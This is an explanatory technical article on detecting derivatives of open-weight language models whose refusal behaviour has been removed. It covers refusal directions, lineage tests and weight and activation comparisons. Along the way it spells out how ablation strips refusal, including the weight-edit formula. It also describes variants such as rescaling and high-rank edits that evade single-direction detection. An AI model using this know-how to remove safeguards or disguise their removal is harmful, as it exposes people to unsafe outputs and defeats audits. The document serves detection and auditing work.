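# Detecting removed refusal and safety behaviour in derivatives of open-weight models

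## How open-weight models refuse, and how refusal is removed

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are among the best known. Before publishing such a model, a developer usually trains it to decline harmful requests. The effects of that training are stored in the model's parameters, so anyone who has them can undo it. Many people do this and publish the altered model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026.

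A derivative is a model made by altering, merging or compressing another model's weights. An uncensored model is a derivative whose publisher presents it as refusing less than its parent, or not at all. A publisher's description is weak evidence of what a file contains, so researchers compare the derivative with the developer's original release. They examine the weights, the two models' internal activity on the same prompts, or both. Understanding these comparisons requires some knowledge of where refusal sits in a model and how people remove it.

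### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training. There are billions of them, mostly arranged in rectangular grids called matrices, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights and a particular input, so they change with the prompt. Comparing the weights of an original model and its derivative therefore requires only their files, while comparing activations requires running both models on chosen prompts.

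Most open-weight models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. If one layer detects that a request asks for help with a crime, it must add that information to the residual stream before a later layer can use it.

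The residual stream at a given token is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular combination of those numbers, and the point can lie at different distances along it. Many concepts, including sentiment and topic, seem to correspond to such directions. Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

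Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has little consistent tendency to refuse. Post-training on example conversations and ratings of replies turns it into an instruction-tuned model that answers questions but refuses some of them. Many developers publish both models. Prompts for the instruction-tuned model are formatted with a chat template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. These tokens matter a good deal for refusal.

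Refusal comes mostly from post-training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced it through OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model for which the developer, Ai2, releases checkpoints from both pretraining and post-training. The direction that separates refused from answered requests in the instruction-tuned model had a cosine of only 0.155 with its counterpart in the base model, about twice that of a matched control. The model's representation of moral content, by contrast, formed during pretraining, and post-training rotated it once without rebuilding it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) gives a consistent example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which deleting the instruction-tuned model's own refusal direction made it comply with a harmful request, while deleting the direction learned from the base model had no effect.

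### The refusal direction

The result on which most of the detection work rests dates from 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the instruction, and averaged the recordings for each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector:

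r = μ − ν

Here μ is the mean activation on harmful instructions and ν is the mean on harmless ones. The direction of r is the direction in which the two means differ, and its length is the distance between them. Each combination of layer and template position gives one candidate for r. The team kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts while disturbing other behaviour least.

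A difference between averages shows only a correlation, so the researchers tested whether r causes refusal by changing the activations directly. They first removed the component of the residual stream along r, at every layer and every token, and gave the models 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The unaltered models had refused nearly all of these instructions, but the altered models refused less often and produced unsafe answers. The researchers then added r to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused them. Gemma 7B, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

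Deleting the component while the model runs doesn't change the model file. Arditi and colleagues also showed that editing the weights so that no part of the model can write along the direction has exactly the same effect as the deletion. This edit is ablation, though people who publish the edited models often call it "abliteration". It involves no training and no examples of harmful answers.

Ablation also seemed to do little damage to the model's other abilities. On standard tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic, the ablated copy of the largest model in each family scored within about one and a half points of the original. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, where those same models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Later comparisons found other changes. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave two original releases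 and their ablated derivatives a decision task on which the originals never refused in 10,800 decisions. The ablated copies still made different decisions, and stated confidence fell in the Gemma derivative and rose in the Qwen one. In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked an original Gemma model and a published ablated derivative to repair vulnerable Java code. Only 24.9% of the original's patches could be applied to the code, compared with 65.0% of the derivative's. Ablation can therefore change how a model behaves on ordinary tasks, which matters to anyone who deploys an ablated derivative. It also means that a change on ordinary tasks doesn't prove that someone made a separate edit unrelated to refusal.

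Arditi and colleagues called their finding an existence proof and warned that it might not hold for larger or later models. They also pointed out that "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or deleting the vector. The vector itself might represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name.

### What later work changed

More than one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found cones in which every direction controls refusal. The cones had up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones of more dimensions, plausibly because their residual stream has more room (5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter model, against 1,536 in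 the smallest). Some of the directions are also independent, in that deleting one does not change how strongly the model's activations express the other. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting each additional independent direction suppressed refusal further, which suggests that they are not all versions of the same thing.

The directions differ greatly in how much they affect refusal, however. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B that governs refusal and several smaller ones that strengthen or weaken it. Some of the smaller ones correspond to recognisable features, such as role-play or a hypothetical story.

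In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, grouped by the reason for refusing. The sets covered hate speech and crime, but also incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions typically fell between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions are related but clearly distinct. Adding any one of them pushed the model to refuse both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Removing a direction was more selective, because removing the one for safety refusals made those refusals collapse, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the sets unrelated to safety.

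A single direction is a good first approximation for detection. The averaged direction captures the dominant part of the refusal mechanism, so measuring along it should detect an edit aimed at it. The known gap is that a one-direction measurement can miss part of the effect of an edit that spreads over several directions. If an ablated model still says "I can't do that" when asked for today's weather, that does not necessarily mean it has kept its safety training.

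Because models refuse harmful prompts, the original method's average over those prompts might reflect either the harm or the refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the two separately. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens. As they explain in a LessWrong post about the work, activations at the end of the instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template group by whether the model is going to refuse. At the end of the template, a harmful request that the model accepts is therefore grouped with harmless ones.

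To show that the difference was causal, Zhao and colleagues appended to each instruction a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse in ordinary use. A commenter on the post objected that a "No" to a direct question is hardly a refusal, and the team conceded that their refusal direction may encode little more than the tendency to produce refusal-like words. This weakens the case for calling it a "refusal direction" more than it weakens the finding that the two directions have different effects.

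Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal recognition of harm. A derivative can therefore still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones and answer both. A test would wrongly pass this derivative if it read activations at the wrong token, or if it treated any difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt as a sign of working refusal. By October 2026, *Risk and Refusal*, a study of how models respond to users with suicidal thoughts, treated both results as background, saying that refusal may occupy richer subspaces and that recognising harm and refusing appear to be separable.

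*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found the same refusal representation in a transformer and in Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model with no attention. A single rotation maps the transformer's representation onto Falcon-Mamba's. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond a Single Direction* that in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, refusal depends on that text as well as on the activations. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that the decision to refuse can form anywhere along the chain.

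### The kinds of derivative

Ablation is one of several ways to produce a model that does not refuse. It is quick, and *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that ablated versions appear within days of essentially every popular release. Practitioners have moved from the single full-strength edit of 2024 to versions that use several directions or remove only part of each, so the term now covers edits that may not all look alike.

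Fine-tuning-based removal means training the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. This can update all of the weights, or leave them frozen and train an adapter, a small low-rank update added to them. Some people publish the adapter as a separate file, which others can inspect. Others merge it into the weights and publish what looks like any other complete model. It is hard to infer intent from the result because, as Russinovich notes, even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. Someone who trains a model to write better product descriptions may unintentionally make it refuse less.

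In a third route, the publisher post-trains the base model on conversations from which they have filtered out the refusals. One producer in the 10a Labs survey has worked with refusal-filtered data since January 2024. Strictly speaking, this route does not remove refusal, because the base model has only a faint precursor of it. Comparing the resulting model with the developer's instruction-tuned release would show large differences everywhere, most of them simply because the two were post-trained separately.

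Merges blend the weights of two or more models, often to combine an uncensored model with one that reasons better. Merging dilutes any trace that refusal removal left in one parent model and mixes it with the other parents' changes. 10a Labs found 547 merges, a small share of the total.

Quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on a laptop or a home graphics card, are far more common. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored models, about 2.4 for each original. Most of the people who make these copies did not remove the refusals themselves, and the copies stay online in other accounts when a site takes down the source. Quantisation slightly changes nearly every number in the file, which can undo part of an edit. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) describes an ablated build of an NVIDIA Nemotron model. According to the build's documentation,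 92 to 100% of the intended removal remained in the attention matrices and some others, but only 52% remained in 28 further matrices stored at 4 bits, because rounding had undone much of the change.

Developers can also combine these methods. Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, which the commercial service Venice.ai commissioned, was made with both fine-tuning and ablation, and the community then produced 73 repackaged copies of it. Model metadata does not always identify the method used. In the 10a Labs data, 21% of the original uncensored models had no metadata indicating how refusal was removed, and a further 17% were recognisable as ablations but had no indication of the tool. These shares are rough because they come from a single pass by a language model, which no human checked.

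### Three questions that need different evidence

Whether a model has had its safety removed involves three questions: whether someone changed the weights, whether the change affected the refusal mechanism, and whether the model now complies with harmful requests. The answers often agree, but *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tested published derivatives for all three and found cases at each step where one answer did not imply the next.

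Comparing two files can show whether the weights differ, but every derivative differs from its parent, including harmless ones. Even a distinctive pattern of change does not show whether the edit weakened or strengthened refusal. Hurtado took an already ablated model and applied an edit designed to strengthen refusal. The model went back to refusing everything in the test set, while a comparison copy without the strengthening edit refused 12%. Hurtado's measure of weight change still gave its maximum value, as it does for a straightforward ablation.

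Activations are the main way to tell whether the refusal mechanism changed, because they show what the model computes when it receives a harmful prompt. In another of Hurtado's checks, an edit at right angles to the usual refusal direction again produced the maximum weight signal. But the model kept refusing, and the gap between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction stayed at 99% of its original size.

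Testing a model's answers is the only way to establish whether it complies with harmful requests. Of 71 supposedly uncensored checkpoints that Hurtado processed in full, 14 still refused. Their publishers may have done the edit badly, or a reasoning model may have kept refusing through its chain of thought, but in either case the label was wrong about the behaviour. A model that has not been modified can also comply. Arditi and colleagues made an unaltered Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests by adding a meaningless string to the prompt, which suppressed the refusal direction.

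Some models rarely refuse harmful requests even as originally released. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measured a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out, of about 70% for the original Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. According to 10a Labs, uncensored models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) averaged 74.1%, while unmodified models averaged 19.2%. The two papers used different sets of requests, so their figures are only loosely comparable, but a derivative of that Mistral model could comply with most harmful test requests without anyone having tampered with its refusal behaviour.

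A model's compliance rate can also depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. Arditi and colleagues found that their ablated Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the rates were 79.2% with the prompt and 74.8% without it. A compliance rate is informative only when compared with the original release's rate on the same requests, under the same system prompt.

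## Finding the original release to compare against

An examiner needs to know which release a derivative came from before comparing the two. The publisher often names the original on the model card, the page that describes a model on its hosting site. If the card is missing or wrong, several tests can find evidence of descent in the weights. These tests identify a model's family with few errors. It is harder to tell whether the derivative came from the developer's base model or its instruction-tuned release, and that distinction matters most for refusal.

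### Declared parents

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent in the base_model metadata field. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the field on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure of under 30%. When the field is missing, the text of the model card sometimes names the parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) removed the field from the cards of derivatives and collected the model names that remained. The correct base model was among them in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases.

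Few people check the base model that a model card declares. In the survey *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40.0% of people who publish models and 45.3% of those who reuse them named an undocumented base model as an obstacle to tracing lineage. Both groups verified a parent through metadata and reputation, without inspecting the model itself. Some model cards also declare a false origin. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites the Llama3-V project of 2024, which turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model.

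A quick first check is to compare the shapes of the two models' tensors (the arrays that hold the weights), which are listed at the start of each file. A model with 32 layers can't be an ordinary fine-tune of one with 28. Matching shapes are much weaker evidence that one model derives from the other, because developers often reuse an architecture and train it from scratch. OpenLLaMA, for example, has the same shapes as Meta's Llama but shares no weights with it.

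### Testing for a shared origin

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started training from independent random weights. The method relies on the fact that reordering the thousands of hidden units in an MLP, together with their connections, doesn't change the model's output. The units' initial order is therefore arbitrary, but ordinary training preserves it. As a result, unit 500 in a fine-tune still resembles unit 500 in its parent, but has no special relation to unit 500 in a model that started separately.

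The inputs are the two sets of weights. For each layer, the test computes the cosine between every hidden unit in one model and every unit in the other, then finds the best one-to-one matching. It scores that matching with a rank correlation:

s = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of hidden units and π(i) is the unit in the second model that matches unit i in the first. The score is 1 if every unit matches the unit with the same number and close to 0 if the matching is random. The test converts each layer's score into a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the models were independent, then combines the p-values across layers using Fisher's method.

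Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. It found all 69 related pairs, including those involving Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. Because the p-values are exact, the examiner can set the false-alarm rate by choosing a threshold.

These p-values are exact only if both models have the same architecture and nobody has reordered the hidden units. A second version of the test doesn't require either condition. It matches the units twice, using two different sets of activations inside the MLP, and checks whether the two matchings agree. The result is not an exact p-value, though it behaved like one on 141 independent pairs. This version can also compare individual layers, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

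Either version shows only that two models are related. A base model, its instruction-tuned release and every fine-tune of those two all count as related.

### From family to parent

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, also called modelDNA, compares a suspect model with a database of possible parents. It samples the same positions in corresponding matrices, so it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model. It then combines four similarity measures into a probability and reports a match at 0.90 or above. On published models with documented parents, it ranked the true parent first in all 13 cases and produced no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. True parents scored at least 0.943, and unrelated models scored at most 0.660.

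The benchmark is small, and it excludes incorrect parents from the same family as the true parent because they are related to the derivative. When two candidates from one family score within 0.03 of each other, the tool reports a tie. A fine-tune of Mistral 7B can match versions 0.1 and 0.3 equally well.

Working out which of two related models came first requires a measure that changes in one direction during training. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) link the models whose weights are closest, then decide which model in each link is the parent using kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of weights contains. Kurtosis tends to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning. An algorithm then finds the family tree that best fits both the weight distances and the kurtosis. On four collections of 105 vision models each, between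 83% and 100% of the recovered links connected the right models in the right direction. The method requires knowing whether each model was produced by pretraining or fine-tuning, and it mostly does not cover merged models.

Results on language models are less consistent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) identified the root of a family tree in 22 of 25 trials using training data, but in only 15 of 25 using held-out data, where guessing would succeed 13.7% of the time. All ten failures on held-out data occurred on two of the five tree designs.

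Refusal itself can serve as a fingerprint, although the derivative being checked may have had its refusal removed. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, average the harmful-versus-harmless direction over a model's middle layers and compare the result between models. This method assigned all 76 derivatives to the right family. Similarity to the parent was at least 0.966 for quantised copies and between 0.669 and 0.785 for merges. It fell to about 0.5 for two models with broken safety training, still far above the values for unrelated models, which were under 0.1.

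Xu and Sheng's own data cast doubt on their suggestion that such a drop could serve as evidence of tampering. One ordinary fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.681, and a pruned Llama 3.1 8B derivative scored only 0.295 against a quantised copy from the same family. A measure that refusal removal affects less directly is safer for establishing lineage.

### When only the outputs are available

A model behind an online service offers no weights to inspect. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, work from its replies to short random prompts. They record the first token that each model produces and compute an agreement rate:

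μ = (number of prompts on which both models give the same token) / (number of prompts)

A raw agreement rate is hard to interpret alone because unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so the test also measures the suspect's agreement with a set of control models. It accepts a candidate parent only if that candidate's rate is significantly higher than every other model's after correcting for multiple comparisons.

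With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the parents the test reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the true parents. Using more prompts found more parents but also more false ones, because the test began to detect similarities with causes other than parentage. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, 55% of the reported parents were correct on a benchmark of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% were correct on a more varied benchmark. None of the models had more than about 4 billion parameters.

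Zhu and colleagues give a reason to compare weights rather than outputs when the weights are available. They found that CodeLlama's output probabilities differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than Amber's did, even though Amber was trained independently.

Two later methods address parts of the problem. *Stemma* (2026) uses the candidate parent's next-token scores but needs only text from the suspect, and it assumes the provider hasn't adapted to the test prompts. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of possible origins with a statistical guarantee. When several candidates are siblings, a set is often more accurate than a single best match.

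### Base model or instruction-tuned release

The usual fingerprints can identify a model's family, but they don't help determine which release within that family it came from. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared official base models with their instruction-tuned versions using three existing measures and a new one. All four gave scores between 0.997 and 1.000.

A finer measure did separate them, using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ranked by size. Chen and colleagues took the 256 largest directions in each matrix and measured how well the two models' sets lined up, concentrating on the worst-aligned parts. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.823 against its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B scored 0.208 against its own. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a small public instruction set, the fine-tuned models scored between 0.889 and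 0.976 against their parent, depending on how much of the data the team used. A lightly tuned derivative should therefore line up better with its parent than with the other release, though heavy training would make the difference harder to see.

The reason to take this trouble is simple arithmetic. Let B be a matrix in the base model, I the same matrix in the instruction-tuned release, and D the same matrix in the derivative. The weight difference, written ΔW, is the derivative's matrix minus the reference's. If someone built D from the base model but an examiner compares it with I, then

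ΔW = D − I = (D − B) − (I − B)

The first bracket is the change that the derivative's publisher made by training. The second, which is subtracted, is everything the developer's post-training added, including refusal. The comparison will therefore seem to show that someone removed the release's safeguards, although D, like the models trained on refusal-filtered data, never had them. A deployer may still need to know only that the derivative lacks those safeguards.

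The difference between an instruction-tuned model and its base model includes much more than refusal. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined this difference and found directions related to solving equations, writing marketing plans and composing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. An examiner who compared a derivative of the instruction-tuned model with the base model would measure all of these changes too.

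The opposite mistake can be less damaging. Hurtado scored an ablated Qwen3 instruction-tuned model against the pretrained base instead of its true parent. The share of the squared weight difference in its largest single direction fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the test still detected the edit because ablation remained the largest low-rank part of the difference. The test might miss a weaker edit among the developer's own changes.

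A model's immediate parent isn't always the right reference. Suppose someone fine-tunes an ablated model to write fiction and correctly names that model as the parent. Comparing the two would show only the fiction training. To find the ablation, an auditor has to trace the model's ancestry back to the developer's original release. Hurtado argues that the reference should come with proof of origin, such as a file hash signed by the developer, and that an auditor should not simply accept the model an uploader names.

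### Making the copies comparable

Quantised copies need converting back to ordinary numbers before subtraction. Their row order may also need restoring, because the program that produces GGUF files, a common format for running models on home computers, reorders some attention rows in Llama-type models. After Bin Adil and Aamir reversed this step, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its full-precision parent, against 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

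A cosine of 0.998 between two sets of weights leaves room for a deliberate edit. If the two sets have equal overall size and cosine c, their relative difference is √(2 − 2c), which here is about 6%. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, had a cosine of 0.9998 with its parent, a difference of only 2%. For this reason, modelDNA can't reliably distinguish a 4-bit copy from a light fine-tune, although it still finds the right parent.

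Ablation is also small by this measure. Mistral 7B's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, so removing one direction changes a matrix by roughly 1/√4096, or 1.6%, if that direction carries an average share of the weights. The rounding error from quantisation is larger in total but spreads over every direction, leaving about 0.1% in each. Along the edited direction, the ablation would be about 16 times larger than the rounding error. This rough estimate assumes evenly spread errors, but it explains why a test for concentrated change can succeed where a test for total change fails. Quantising the original release in the same format shows how much difference rounding alone produces. The estimate does not cover how well activation scans tolerate quantisation.

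For merges, Bin Adil and Aamir recover each parent's share by treating the merged weights y as a mixture of the parents' weights xᵢ:

y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ, where Σ αᵢ = 1

The parents are usually fine-tunes of the same model, so they are nearly identical. Requiring the shares to sum to one makes the calculation depend on how the parents differ. For Monarch-7B, whose author published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method needs a list of candidate parents, and when the true parent is missing from it, the method spreads the shares over more distant ancestors.

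If all of a merge's parents come from one original release, that release can serve as the reference. The merge's weight difference from the release is then approximately the weighted sum of its parents' differences, so an ablated parent with a share of 0.3 contributes about three-tenths of its edit.

An adapter published alone is already a weight difference, so the examiner doesn't need to subtract anything. But the file contains none of the parent's weights, so weight-based lineage tests have nothing to match. The adapter's shapes can rule out some parents, but otherwise the examiner has to rely on the declared one, which they also need to run the adapter and record activations. If someone has merged the adapter into a full model, its limited rank can help identify the parent. An adapter of rank 16 changes each matrix along at most 16 directions. If subtracting a candidate release leaves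 a difference of about that rank, the candidate is very probably the exact parent, because a wrong reference would normally leave differences in every direction. Saving the merged weights at limited precision adds slight noise, so Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen count only singular values above a threshold.

Tensor names vary between formats, so modelDNA translates them into standard roles, such as "attention query, layer 12", before comparing models. If it can't compute one of its measures, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so that the missing value doesn't count as evidence that the models are related. Added or deleted layers are harder to handle. modelDNA returned no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers made its 48 layers by stacking layers copied from a 32-layer parent. The layer-by-layer test from Zhu and colleagues could in principle trace each of the 48 layers to the parent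 layer it came from, and that parent layer could then serve as its reference.

Finally, a comparison of files finds nothing when an operator suppresses refusal only by altering activations at run time.

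## What ablation changes in the weights

Ablation stops a model's layers from writing along the refusal direction, so it makes the same kind of small change to every matrix it modifies. An examiner can look for that change in the difference between the derivative's weights and the original model's.

### The trace of one direction

Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream. Each layer of a standard transformer has two such matrices, the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection matrix. When W receives an activation vector a, the layer adds Wa to the stream. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The amount W writes along r is rᵀWa, which depends on W only through the row vector rᵀW.

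Ablation at strength α replaces W with

W′ = W − α r rᵀW

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* gives this formula for full strength, where α = 1. Multiplying both sides by rᵀ shows the effect of the edit. Because rᵀr = 1, the result is rᵀW′ = (1 − α) rᵀW. At full strength the layer writes nothing along r, whatever the prompt, and at α = 0.5 it writes half as much as before. Subtracting the original matrix gives the weight difference:

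ΔW = W′ − W = −α r rᵀW

Every column of ΔW is a multiple of r, so the matrix has rank one. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into parts, each with a left singular vector (a direction in the output, which here is the residual stream), a right singular vector (the pattern of inputs that produces that output) and a singular value (the size of the part). ΔW has only one nonzero singular value, equal to α times the length of rᵀW. The corresponding left singular vector is r or −r, since the decomposition doesn't fix the sign. The right singular vector is rᵀW scaled to length 1, which an examiner who knows r can calculate from the original release.

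A small example shows the arithmetic. Take W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], r = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1. Then

rᵀW = (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4) = (3.0, 4.4)

ΔW = −[[1.8, 2.64], [2.4, 3.52]]

The weight change has only one nonzero singular value, √(3.0² + 4.4²), or about 5.33. The edited matrix is [[−0.8, −0.64], [0.6, 0.48]], and multiplying it on the left by rᵀ gives (0, 0), as expected.

To measure how concentrated a change is, divide the square of the largest singular value by the sum of the squares of all of them:

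E₁ = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

For the ablation above, E₁ is 100%. A more diffuse change, such as the diagonal matrix diag(0.3, 0.4), has singular values of 0.4 and 0.3, so its E₁ is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.3²), or 64%. This is high partly because E₁ can't be below 50% in a matrix with only two directions. In a matrix with 4,096 directions, a perfectly even change would have an E₁ of 0.02%.

Hurtado calls this share E₁ and averages it over the attention output and MLP down-projection matrices in the middle third of a model's layers. It takes little computation because the squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of ΔW, so only the largest singular value has to be found by decomposition.

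### Several directions, partial strength and rescaling

Published ablations often depart from this simple case. *Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how several kinds of edit affect the top direction's share in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Ablation edits every expert's matrix with the same r, so *Cleave* calculated the share both for each expert's matrix separately and for 32 of them placed side by side as one wide matrix.

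| Change to the weights | Size relative to the original | Top share, each matrix separately | Top share, 32 matrices together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of one direction | 3.34% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Ablation of two directions | 3.84% | 0.722 | 0.720 |
| Ablation of three directions | 4.14% | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| Unrelated rank-one updates | 3.34% | 1.000 | 0.043 |
| Unrelated rank-two updates | 3.84% | 0.529 | 0.023 |
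| Synthetic rank-16 update | 3.34% | 0.083 | 0.005 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 2.65% | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The sizes in the table are all similar, so the total amount of change is of little use in identifying its cause. The shares differ far more. With one direction, the share is 0.998, just short of the theoretical 1, probably because the weights are stored at limited precision.

When an edit removes several directions, ΔW has as many nonzero singular values as there are directions, and the largest one's share of the squared change falls. In the two-direction edit, the two largest parts together still held 99.7% of the squared change across the 32 matrices. An examiner can therefore count how many directions hold nearly all of the change. But each singular vector may be a mixture of the removed directions, because the decomposition ranks parts by size and requires them to be perpendicular. For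 such an edit, it is useful to measure how much of r lies within the space that the leading vectors span.

Some ablation methods change the weights along many more directions than others. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared direction-based edits, which had ranks from one to six, with a newer method that optimises each matrix directly and makes changes of rank 50. If those 50 components were equal in size, each would account for only 2% of the squared change. A test for a single dominant direction could miss such an edit, even though it would use little more than 1% of the directions available in a 4,096-dimensional stream.

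Some edits use a different r in each layer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), an interpretability study, extracted a separate refusal direction for every layer in each of five models. Such an edit still has rank one in each matrix, and the attention and MLP matrices within a layer can still share a direction, but the leading vectors of distant layers may point in different directions.

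Partial strength doesn't affect concentration. Halving α in the example halves the singular value to 2.66 but leaves E₁ at 100%. If r is known, the strength can be recovered from the weights using a measure that Hurtado defines for any direction, here written for r:

δ = 1 − (rᵀW′)·(rᵀW) / ‖rᵀW‖²

Substituting rᵀW′ = (1 − α) rᵀW gives δ = α. In the half-strength example, rᵀW′ is (1.5, 2.2), and the formula gives 1 − 14.18 / 28.36 = 0.5.

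Rescaling is a bigger problem for E₁. Some variants of ablation multiply each row of the edited matrix by its own factor, often to restore the row's original length. The difference from the original then includes a small change to every row, and these changes don't all lie along r. Of the 23 published ablations that Huang and colleagues examined, 15 had a top share of at least 0.96, but seven scored between 0.014 and 0.463. The team classed the two lowest as rescaled. The highest score among 21 derivatives with no refusal removal was 0.429, for a merged adapter, so no threshold on this share alone would have separated the two groups.

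Full-strength ablation leaves another trace, which survives rescaling. The rows of the edited example matrix, (−0.8, −0.64) and (0.6, 0.48), are multiples of each other, so one of its singular values is zero. Multiplying each row by its own factor keeps the rows parallel, so that singular value stays zero. In a large matrix, the corresponding sign is a collapse in the smallest singular value. Huang and colleagues found that this value is informative only when compared with the original's. Without that comparison, the check gave its maximum reading on 17 of the 21 unablated derivatives, because their matrices already contained singular values near zero. Partial ablation doesn't cause the collapse.

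A model card may not reveal which variant a publisher used. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, found that the card of a widely used ablation of Llama 3.1 8B described the standard recipe. Huang and colleagues measured the same model and found a weight change of 22.6% with a top share of only 0.014. Most of the other ablations they tested had changed the weights by 2 to 5%. Restoring row lengths would normally add little to the change, since removing one direction out of thousands barely shortens a row. The file therefore probably contains a larger rescaling or another change that the card omits.

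### Rounding

Because rounding errors spread over all directions, rounding alone gave a top share of only 0.004 in Huang and colleagues' 8-bit test. The harder case is a quantised copy of an ablated model, in which both changes are present. If the rounding error is independent of the edit, the squared sizes add up, and the ablation's share is roughly

(size of ablation)² / ((size of ablation)² + (size of rounding)²)

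With the sizes in the table, 3.34% for the ablation and 2.65% for 8-bit rounding, the share is about 61%. It would be only 7% for the 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B in the previous section, where rounding changed the weights by about 6% and an ablation would change them by about 1.6%.

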